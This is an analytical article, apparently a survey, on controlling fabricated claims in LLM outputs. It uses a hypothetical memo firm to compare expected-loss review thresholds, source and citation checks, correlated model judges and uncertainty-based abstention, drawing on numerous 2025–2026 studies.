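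*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, all of the accounting and consulting firm EY, suggests different limits on unsupported claims for different services. It would allow fewer than one per 1,000 outputs in audit, up to five in tax and up to ten in consulting, where experts usually interpret the output before anyone acts on it. The paper is the firm's own account, and it labels the table of limits "hypothetical", so the figures aren't evidence of what EY achieves.

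The memo firm would find even the loosest of these limits hard to meet. If a whole memo counts as one output, the firm starts with 400 fabricated claims per 1,000 outputs. Human review of every claim would reduce that to 120, still 12 times the consulting limit. If each claim counts as an output, the firm starts with 20 per 1,000, and review reduces that to 6, which is within the limit. A firm that copied EY's numbers would first have to define an output.

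Tiers can also sort errors by probable cause. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, present a framework for financial institutions with a model tier (e.g. excessive randomness), a context tier (e.g. an ambiguous prompt) and a data tier (e.g. outdated information). If an error persists after a fix, the system passes it to another tier or to a person.

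Knowing the cause of a fabrication helps an engineer choose a repair, but not decide how much to check the output. A model might invent a borrower's name and a harmless footnote for the same reason, but only the invented name could send a loan to the wrong person. A bank that adopted Pesaranghader and Li's framework would still need to rank its tasks by stakes. They claim that it reduces hallucinations in data extraction, but they report no measurements.

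### Where tiers fail

Putting a claim in the right tier depends on an accurate estimate of the loss if it is wrong. If the firm estimates that loss at $200, its threshold is about 3.6%, and it releases the claim with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the true loss is $1,000, the firm should have reviewed the claim, and releasing such claims costs an extra $9 each on average. Lonkar recommends using monetary estimates only when there is evidence for them, and otherwise ranking errors by severity and counting how often each kind occurs. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one serious one.

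Rare disasters are especially easy to leave out of an estimate. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong claims cost $50 each and the other costs $2 million. The average loss is then about $2,050, and the threshold for review is about 0.35%. But the firm has roughly a two-in-three chance of releasing a month's 400 fabrications without a disaster, and its managers could then easily conclude that errors cost $50 each and set the threshold at 14%.

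The expected-loss rule may be a poor guide if one error could bankrupt the firm, even when the average is correct, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Lonkar's separate limits for critical errors help here because good results elsewhere can't offset a failure. On an ordinary average, a system that is perfect on nine of ten equally weighted measures but always gets the tenth, account numbers, wrong would score 90%, ahead of one that scores 85% on everything.

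A large total loss from small errors doesn't by itself mean that the firm should review more. If all 20,000 claims had $50 at stake, releasing them unchecked would cost $20,000 a month. Reviewing them would cost $100,000 and prevent only $14,000 of losses. The rule fails when damage grows faster than the number of errors. A client might forgive one invented statistic but leave after three. Before any check, about a third of the firm's memos contain at least one fabrication, so a regular client would soon see three. The rule also fails if 200 memos repeat one invented figure. At $50 per memo, the total loss is $10,000, and a single $5 review could prevent most of it.

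### Too few reviewers

The rule so far assumes that the firm can hire a reviewer whenever a review is worth the money, but the firm may have only a few people who know the subject. Shoeibi and colleagues concede that human verification doesn't scale to a large company's use of AI.

Suppose the memo firm can review only 4,000 of its 20,000 claims. If it chooses them at random, they will include about 80 fabrications, and the reviewers will catch 56. If 220 of the 400 fabrications are in 100 memos on obscure subjects, as in the earlier example, the firm can review all 2,000 claims in those memos and 2,000 of the others. Its reviewers will see about 240 fabrications and catch 168. This is three times as many for the same work, although the reviewers may miss more than 30% of errors in unfamiliar subjects.

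That difference in difficulty matters for deciding what to review first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should not simply start with the answers most likely to be wrong. They propose ranking answers by

Review value = risk of error × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

This is close to the expected-loss rule, but it uses ease of correction instead of 1 − m and impact instead of L. If the firm has enough reviewers, it should review every claim for which the expected benefit of review exceeds the cost. If it doesn't, it should start with the claims that offer the most benefit per dollar or hour of review and continue until the reviewers run out of time.

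Suppose two claims would each cost $200 if wrong and $5 to review. One has a 30% risk of error, but a reviewer would catch the error only 10% of the time, so the expected benefit of reviewing it is $6. The other has a 10% risk, and a reviewer would catch the error 90% of the time, for an expected benefit of $18. Reviewers should therefore check the less risky claim first.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers built from public financial and scientific datasets. They made half the answers wrong, for example by changing a number or adding an unsupported statement. They then ranked the answers twice, once by risk alone and once by review value, using the same risk scores both times. They assumed that reviewers could check the top 20% of each ranking, or 144 answers.

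| Share of wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Still exposed after possible corrections | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Left unreviewed, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

Whether the 144 reviews were chosen by risk or by review value, they found about as many wrong answers as 144 reviews could. A fixed rule could use the available evidence to correct about 43 of the wrong answers found when ranking by risk, compared with 102 when ranking by review value.

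This improvement drew review away from more serious errors. Park and colleagues rated wrong numbers as the easiest errors to correct, though among the least severe, so the reviewers spent much of their time on them. In one run, the ranking by review value left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding and 78% of the unsupported additions, the errors most like fabricated claims.

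The benchmark may underrate the value of reviewing fabrications. Park and colleagues give credit only when the evidence supplies a correction, but a reviewer at the memo firm can delete an invented survey without finding a correction. The results also depend on ratings the researchers chose. The advantage disappeared when they added 0.2 to the two components of the ease-of-correction rating. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment supports ranking by benefit in general more than these particular weights.

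Bachar and colleagues studied a more practical version of the problem, in which a language model decides whether posts and videos break a moderation policy. They trained a second, simpler model to predict how likely each decision was to be correct. If the probability was too low, the system sent the item to a person. They compared this with standard methods that use only the probabilities the language model gives to its possible answers.

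On 900 test decisions by GPT-4o-mini about English text, the trained predictor escalated 148 for review, while the cheapest standard method escalated 331. The published accuracy scores imply that the predictor caught 105 of the 150 errors, nearly as many as the standard method's 117, with less than half the reviews. These were moderation errors rather than fabrications, and the advantage was less consistent on videos in 12 languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, escalations fell from 90 to 20, but the predictor also became worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones, so more errors probably got through.

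The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error and reported that total costs fell from $132 to $38. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the avoided loss for each caught one, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. Without the double counting, and if reviewers catch every error they see, escalation breaks even when 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. About 71% of the decisions escalated by the trained predictor were wrong, compared with 35% for the standard method.

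The trained predictor would then cost about 7% less than trusting the language model every time, while the standard method would cost about 63% more. If reviewers missed 30% of the errors sent to them, even the trained predictor would cost more than no review. A threshold chosen with the corrected formula might do better, but at this price wasted reviews could easily cancel the savings.

Sometimes a firm has too few reviewers to keep serious errors below its limit, however well it prioritizes what they check. Lonkar concludes that such a system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test results. The memo firm would have to issue fewer memos, hire more reviewers or leave the riskiest claims to its analysts.

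### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Checking every claim in a model's memo saves money only if the checks cost less than having a person write the memo. Suppose an analyst charges $400 to write a memo and the model drafts one almost for free. If the draft contains 20 claims and each check costs $5, checking them all costs $100. If each check costs $20, the firm spends $400 on checking and saves nothing.

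The firm loses money well before that point because reviewers miss some errors. With a 2% fabrication rate and a 30% miss rate, a reviewed memo still contains 0.12 fabricated claims on average, an expected loss of $120 at $1,000 per claim. Using the model would save money only if each check cost less than $14, or somewhat more after accounting for the mistakes analysts make themselves.

The objection is strongest when checking means repeating the work. In content moderation, a reviewer has to look at the post and apply the policy, which is the whole job, so the system saves money only on posts that nobody reviews. Similarly, if a research memo cites a survey without saying where to find it, the reviewer may have to search until they are confident that it doesn't exist, which could take longer than finding a real survey.

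Some answers are hard to find but quick to check. An analyst might spend an hour looking for a sales figure in a 150-page annual report, while a reviewer with the page number can confirm it in a minute. Checking is also easier for a reviewer who knows the subject. *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* points out that experienced programmers can fairly easily correct code they could have written themselves, but that people who can't program shouldn't generate code for a safety-critical system.

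A firm can therefore weaken the objection by making its outputs easier to check. Lonkar recommends showing reviewers the original text and its location in the document beside each extracted value. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend blocking any claim without a source. This moves some of the work from the reviewer to the system, although a model can invent sources too. Lonkar also warns that a cheaper system can cost more overall if it creates more manual review, so the firm should compare models by the total cost of a finished memo. Neither Lonkar nor Park and colleagues measured how long human review takes, so the firm would need to time its own reviewers.

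The firm can also review fewer claims, as the expected-loss rule recommends, or use software for some of the checks. If a review costs $5 and catches 70% of errors, a claim with $50 at stake is worth reviewing only when its risk of error is above about 14%, so the firm should release a claim with a 2% risk without review. If software could catch the same 70% of errors for 10 cents a claim, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%, and the claim would be worth checking.

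## Automatic checks against sources, databases and calculations

Software can check all 20,000 of the memo firm's monthly claims for a few cents each. Each automatic check compares a claim with something outside the model that wrote it. Some comparisons have a definite answer, such as whether two numbers match, while others need judgement. The table lists six kinds of check, from most to least certain.

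| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | A date, number or identifier | Valid or invalid | An invention in a plausible form |
| Existence lookup | A cited court case, paper, link or software package | Found or not found | A real source that the memo misdescribes |
| Quotation match | A quotation and the source text | Match or no match | A real quotation taken out of context |
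| Recalculation | Figures and a formula | Same or different result | Invented inputs |
| Source support | A claim and a passage | Supported, contradicted or not mentioned | A passage that is itself wrong or out of date |
| Model judge | A claim, preferably with evidence | A verdict, sometimes with a probability | Errors that the judge would also make |

### Rules and lookups

A simple rule can reject a market share of 130% or a survey dated next year without searching anything. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on 2,526 real and fabricated references, mostly to machine learning papers. Some checkers could use rules about years, author names and the format of DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. These rules raised the detection rate by about 5 percentage points overall and by about 18 points for the easiest fabrications.

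Lookups test whether a cited source exists. *CheckIfExist* (2026), for example, presents a tool that searches three scholarly databases for a reference and compares its title, authors and other fields with the records it finds. The comparison matters because a fabricated reference can include a real paper's DOI. In Kim and colleagues' main test, a checker that only tested whether the DOI existed caught 22% of the fabrications.

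Lookups can also fail to find real sources, because each database covers only part of the literature. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, it tended to call a reference fabricated as soon as one search found nothing. It caught 97% of the fabrications but also flagged 48% of the real references. They recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it, and sending it to a person if only one lacks it. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, a large audit of biomedical papers similarly counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools and found that limited database coverage, incomplete records and mistakes in extracting references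 from documents reduced their performance.

Kim and colleagues got their best results from a fixed program that settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the system caught 99% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound for such a system.

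In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web links with a program that requests each address. If the request fails, the program looks for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, while the absence of one suggests that the link was fabricated. They estimate that 3–13% of the links from ten models and research agents were fabricated, though the archive is missing some real pages.

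Rao and colleagues then let three models check their own links and replace the bad ones. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, so this method also depends on the model acting on the results.

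A software package can pass an existence check even if a model made up its name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6–5.0% of the package names that five recent models mentioned didn't exist. Attackers can register such names and fill the packages with malware, and a lookup will then find them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A list of packages the firm has approved would be a safer reference than the whole registry.

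### Quotations and calculations

Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphenation and quotation marks. A match proves that the source contains the words, but not that they mean what the memo implies. If a report states "we do not expect prices to fall before 2028", the fragment "prices to fall before 2028" will match. The firm can reduce this risk by requiring memos to quote whole sentences.

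Exact matching can also make a less certain check more reliable. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) used a language model to help check whether cited pages agreed with answers. The model could pass answers but not fail them, and it had to quote the page word for word each time it passed one. Where a decision against an answer required judgement, a person made it. The memo firm could similarly require a model judge to copy the sentence that supports its approval, then use software to confirm that the sentence appears in the source.

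Recalculation is just as mechanical. Suppose a memo states that heat-pump installations rose 12%, from 50,000 to 54,000. A program divides the increase by the starting figure, gets 8% and flags the claim. If the memo had stated 8%, the claim would have passed even if the model had invented both totals, so the totals also need to be checked against a trusted source. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the latest official figure is 5.00%. The mismatch shows an error but not necessarily a fabrication, since 4.25% may be an old rate.

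Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the steps. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked a DeepSeek model to work out step by step what short Python programs would produce, and compared its claims with a record of each program's actual run. Of 920 claims about values, about ten were wrong, and several of those were in reasoning that reached the right answer.

### Turning recall into reading

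If a model writes from memory that installations rose 8%, a checker has to search for evidence. If the model instead retrieves documents and attaches a passage from them to each claim, the checker only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

Retrieval can also make answers more accurate. Walters and colleagues tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Search raised the models' accuracy by 27 to 42 points when they judged whether claims were true.

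A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted a real source. Walters and colleagues found far lower rates.

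| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate by model |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | The cited page contradicts the answer | 1.0–9.4% of answers |
| Seo and colleagues | The citing sentence scores 1 or 2 out of 5 for fidelity | 12.3–44.9% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues, frontier models | The page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain | 23–61% of cited claims |

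Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions and the tasks. Walters and colleagues asked about single facts and counted only contradictions. Onweller and colleagues used long reports and also counted claims that the cited page didn't mention. Their software also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures they counted may be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover. For the memo firm, an unmentioned claim matters as much as a contradicted one, because an invented survey will usually be missing from the cited page.

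In Onweller and colleagues' experiment, more searching made cited sources less likely to support the models' claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a checker that tested only those two things would have missed the decline.

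Citations may be poorly supported because models don't always read what they cite. Walters and colleagues found that models often answered from the short extracts on a search results page without opening any source. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of these answers, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited. This is only an association, but a second test gives some support for a causal link. A small model, Gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in its instructions. Another small model, Qwen3-8b, still endorsed 8 of 49 when given the page. The firm should therefore put the relevant text in the model's instructions where it can, and still check the result.

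A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model answered yes and cited an outdated article on the company's own site, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. A support check against that article would probably have passed the claim, while a rule about the article's date might have caught the error.

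Seo and colleagues also found that 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but distorted 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku distorted only 12.3% but cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. The firm therefore needs to check whether each source is suitable and whether the output represents it accurately.

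### Asking a second model

A passage can support a claim without using the same words, so software that checks whether a source supports a claim usually uses a language model as the judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap service called JEV, which returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. They gave it 3,000 answers to factual questions, half of them hallucinated, with the relevant evidence. JEV caught 80.1% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly rejected 5.6% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgement, caught 79.6% and wrongly rejected 2.9%.

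Both models may be better than these figures suggest, because many of the supplied labels were wrong. After a person corrected the labels on a subset of 240 answers, JEV's accuracy on that subset was 95.8% and GPT-6's was 98.3%.

Li and colleagues also gave JEV and two GPT models 200 general answers without any reference text. The models agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, little better than chance, yet their average confidence was above 90%. Asking a model whether a memo is accurate without supplying the sources is therefore close to useless as a check.

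The firm can combine a cheap judge with an expensive one by accepting the cheap judge's confident verdicts and escalating the rest. In a test of picking the better answer in 1,610 pairs, this method escalated 31% of the pairs. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, it escalated 74% and cut the cost by only a quarter.

A language model used to judge outputs can approve a wrong answer even when it is given the correct one. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on 142 model outputs that a medically trained panel had scored as failures. The outputs were about rare medical cases, and each judge received the case, the scoring guide, the full output and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of the failures, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B 57% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 89%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialised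 medical model, approved all 138 for which it gave a valid score.

These are small or older models, so the percentages don't show how a current frontier model would do. The set also contained no sound outputs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The outputs were fluent and detailed, which Ajmal and colleagues think swayed the judges. Judges may do better on a simpler task. When Li and colleagues had them compare the final answers in 150 replies with a trusted reference, GPT-6 agreed with the existing labels 97% of the time, and even GPT-4.1 mini agreed 84% of the time. The memo firm should probably have its judge compare one claim with one passage rather than grade a whole memo.

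### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose the memo firm has a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to JEV's results. The table shows the result for the month's 20,000 claims.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Sound claims | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,300 | 18,700 | 20,000 |

Of the 1,300 flagged claims, 320 (about 25%) are fabricated. The check wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, but there are 49 sound claims for every fabricated one, so the wrongly flagged claims outnumber the fabricated ones.

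The check is still valuable. At $5 a claim, reviewing only the flagged claims costs $6,500, compared with $100,000 for reviewing them all. If reviewers again miss 30% of the fabrications they see, they will remove 224 fabrications instead of 280, but the cost per fabrication removed will fall from $357 to about $29.

With f for the fabrication rate, d for the detection rate and a for the false-alarm rate,

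Share of flagged claims that are fabricated = fd / (fd + (1 − f)a)

This share falls as the writing model improves, even if the check stays exactly the same.

| Fabrication rate per claim | Claims flagged | Fabricated claims among them | Share of flags that are right | Fabricated claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 1,600 | 64% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,750 | 800 | 46% | 200 |
| 2% | 1,300 | 320 | 25% | 80 |
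| 1% | 1,150 | 160 | 14% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,015 | 16 | 1.6% | 4 |

If the fabrication rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, fabrications fall by 95% but flags fall by only 22%. The firm would then pay about $5,000 a month to review flags that contain 16 fabrications.

Reducing false alarms cuts reviewers' workload, while catching more fabrications adds to it. At a 2% fabrication rate, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of flags to 516, of which 62% are correct. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% instead increases the number to 1,360, of which 28% are correct.

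Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reference checkers. If 2% of references were fabricated, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, the highest share for any independent checker, and it would miss more than half of the fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of fabrications but also flagged 70% of the real references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct. A test set containing only fabrications can't reveal false flags, because a checker that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own benchmark.

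The false-alarm rate can also change with the subject. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in Kim and colleagues' main test but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. It seems to have treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated. A firm that writes about recent events should measure the rate on recent sources.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge might seem to solve the problem of the 80 fabrications that pass. If each judge misses 20% of fabrications and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, or 16 of the 400. But models tend to fail on the same items. With m for the share each judge misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses,

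Share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among three frontier judges from different providers, each 91–93% accurate. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These judges chose between answers rather than looking for fabrications, but if the same correlation applied to the memo firm's judges, both would miss about 13% of fabrications, or 52 claims instead of 16.

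Adding more judges doesn't help much. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k equally correlated judges are worth:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if the judges were independent. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

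Shared training is a likely cause, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may lack the same facts and absorb the same misconceptions. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented. If one of those models wrote such a name and another judged it from memory, the judge might well approve it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two types of judge, but its data couldn't separate shared training from other explanations, such as overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

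A judge model from another company may be only slightly more independent than one from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

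How independent a check is depends more on the evidence it uses than on which vendor made the checking model. Looking up a package in a registry or redoing a calculation doesn't rely on what the generating model or the checking model learned in training. A model used as a judge comes closer to this independence if it works from a passage that separate software has fetched.

A judge can also lose its independence by reading the results of earlier checks. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao asked models to find security flaws in computer code, with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safeguard. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws with true notes but 64% with these false ones, and the share found by four of seven other models fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. When notes falsely reported that a safeguard was missing, the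 models tended to look for it and find it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

Telling the model to treat the notes sceptically didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by checking each note in a separate request and showing the model which ones were wrong. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy when given false assurances by 12 points on new code, though the gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. These experiments involved code rather than memos, but they suggest that the firm shouldn't show a judge a label such as "source verified" unless it wants the judge to rely on it.

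The firm can measure how independent two checks are by planting 100 known fabrications in old memos, running both checks and counting how many fabrications both miss. If each check misses 20 and the checks are independent, both would miss about four of the same fabrications. If both miss the same 15, the second check catches only five of the 20 that the first missed.

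## Using the model's own uncertainty to withhold claims

The memo firm will have no source or database to check some claims against, and the automatic check will miss some fabrications. The firm can also estimate how uncertain the model is about each claim and leave out the most doubtful ones. This abstention always lowers coverage, the share of claims released, so it is worthwhile only if the uncertainty measure tends to be higher for fabricated claims than for sound ones.

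### Four signals of uncertainty

| Signal | How it works | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | One more answer per repeat |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | One more request |
| Token probabilities | Record the probability the model gave to each token it wrote | Almost none |
| Internal probe | Use a small classifier to read the model's internal activations | Almost none after training |

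Comparing repeated answers to the same question works because guesses tend to vary. A model that is guessing a person's birthday will often give different dates, while one that has seen the birthday many times will usually repeat the same date.

How useful a model's stated confidence is depends on how the firm asks for it. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had open models rate claims against a reference text. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and combining several ratings of the same claim helped further. Asking the models to reason step by step or to highlight the evidence made no reliable difference.

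Token probabilities take little extra compute because the model calculates them anyway. However, a word may be improbable only because the sentence could have been phrased differently. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) compared six scores based on these probabilities, using long answers about subjects such as cities, films and inventions. The best one is designed to ignore differences in wording. On answers by Mistral 7B, its average precision was 36%, which means that roughly 36% of the claims it flagged were false, averaged over different cut-offs. Random flagging would have achieved 19%.

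A probe uses activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) averaged the activations over each answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and trained a simple classifier on the averages to predict whether the answer was right. The firm could do this only with a model it runs itself, because services that sell access to commercial models don't expose activations.

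Whichever signal the firm uses, it needs to separate fabricated claims from sound ones, which good calibration alone doesn't guarantee. In the firm's memos, 98% of the claims are sound, so a model that gave every claim a confidence of 98% would be perfectly calibrated. But the firm couldn't use that score to find the other 2%.

### How confident is confident enough?

The rule for when to guess on a test that penalises errors also applies to releasing a claim. If the claim has a probability p of being right, releasing it earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while withholding it earns nothing. Releasing it is therefore better when

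p > L / (1 + L)

L is the cost of an error divided by the value of a correct answer, so the firm can also calculate it from dollar amounts. The table assumes that a correct claim adds $20 to a memo's value.

| Loss if the claim is wrong | L | Release if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.5 | 71% |
| $300 | 15 | 94% |
| $1,000 | 50 | 98.04% |
| $100,000 | 5,000 | 99.98% |

The firm's average claim, at 98%, falls just short of the threshold for a $1,000 loss. Releasing it unchecked would lose 40 cents on average, so withholding it is slightly better. A $5 review that catches 70% of errors is better still, with an average gain of $8.60. The firm should therefore withhold such a claim only if no reviewer is available.

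At high stakes, the rule requires the firm to distinguish a 98% chance of being right from a 99.98% chance, and models can't estimate their own accuracy nearly that precisely. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, stating the scoring rule in each question. All four scored below zero, so a system that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

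### Asking the same question twice

Kalai and colleagues also used these models to test a simple form of abstention. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

The table compares results with and without this check when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and asterisks mark values derived from the published scores.

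| Model | Correct | Wrong* | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Accuracy fell and the net score rose for all four models. The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus already declined to answer about a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors may have been ones it made more consistently.

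Telling the models about the penalty also helped. With a stated penalty of one point and no consistency check, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Every model scored best with both the instruction and the check. The memo firm could therefore start by stating in its prompts the penalty for an error, which costs almost nothing.

Combining low stakes with two answers still isn't enough for the more demanding thresholds. Based on the error rates derived for the condition with no stated penalty, GPT-5 with the check would score about zero at a penalty of 3 points. At a penalty of 9, all four models would still score lower than if they hadn't answered at all.

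A smaller experiment suggests that a model can abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong. GPT-5-mini left most of the SimpleQA questions unanswered in the earlier comparison with o4-mini, but when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it left only 1.5% unanswered. The share of questions it answered correctly rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess.

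Suppose the two-answer check withheld 68% of the memo firm's wrong claims and 14% of its correct ones, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 272 | 128 | 400 |
| Sound claims | 2,744 | 16,856 | 19,600 |
| Total | 3,016 | 16,984 | 20,000 |

Coverage would fall to 85%, or about 17 claims per memo instead of 20. If errors are independent, the share of memos with at least one fabrication would fall from 33% to about 12%. But 91% of the withheld claims would be sound. Instead of deleting the 3,016 withheld claims, the firm could send them all to reviewers for about $15,000. The reviewers would remove about 190 fabrications, at a cost of $79 per fabrication, compared with $29 per fabrication when reviewing claims flagged by the source check in the earlier example.

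These figures only illustrate the trade-off. SimpleQA consists of hard questions, and a model should give more consistent answers about the routine facts in a memo, so the firm would probably withhold fewer correct claims.

### Confident answers that are wrong

The two-answer check releases a wrong answer if the model gives it twice. More repeats help only if the model sometimes changes its answer. Wang tested repeated answering on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using about 6,100 questions that financial analysts had written about excerpts from company filings. Each model answered every question, and Wang compared that answer with eight further attempts. Even when all eight agreed with the original answer, it was wrong 15–23% of the time, depending on the model.

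Agreement doesn't help detect these confident errors, and the other signals based on a model's outputs did little better. Wang measured the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% by chance. Among the unanimous answers, the best token-probability or self-assessment score reached 55–62%, while the internal probe scored 70–77%.

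Wang supposed that reviewers could check 20% of all answers, starting with the most doubtful. If they chose answers at random instead, they would catch about 20% of the errors.

| Share of errors caught | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | | | |
| Self-assessment | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| **Confident errors only** | | | |
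| Self-assessment | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Combined output signals | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| Probe read before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |

For Llama, the output signals were worse than random selection at finding confident errors, because they directed reviewers to answers that looked uncertain. The probes caught more, but even the best one missed 60% of them. Probes applied to the activations before the model began writing did about as well as probes applied after it had answered, so a system could in principle decline questions that a probe flags without drafting a reply.

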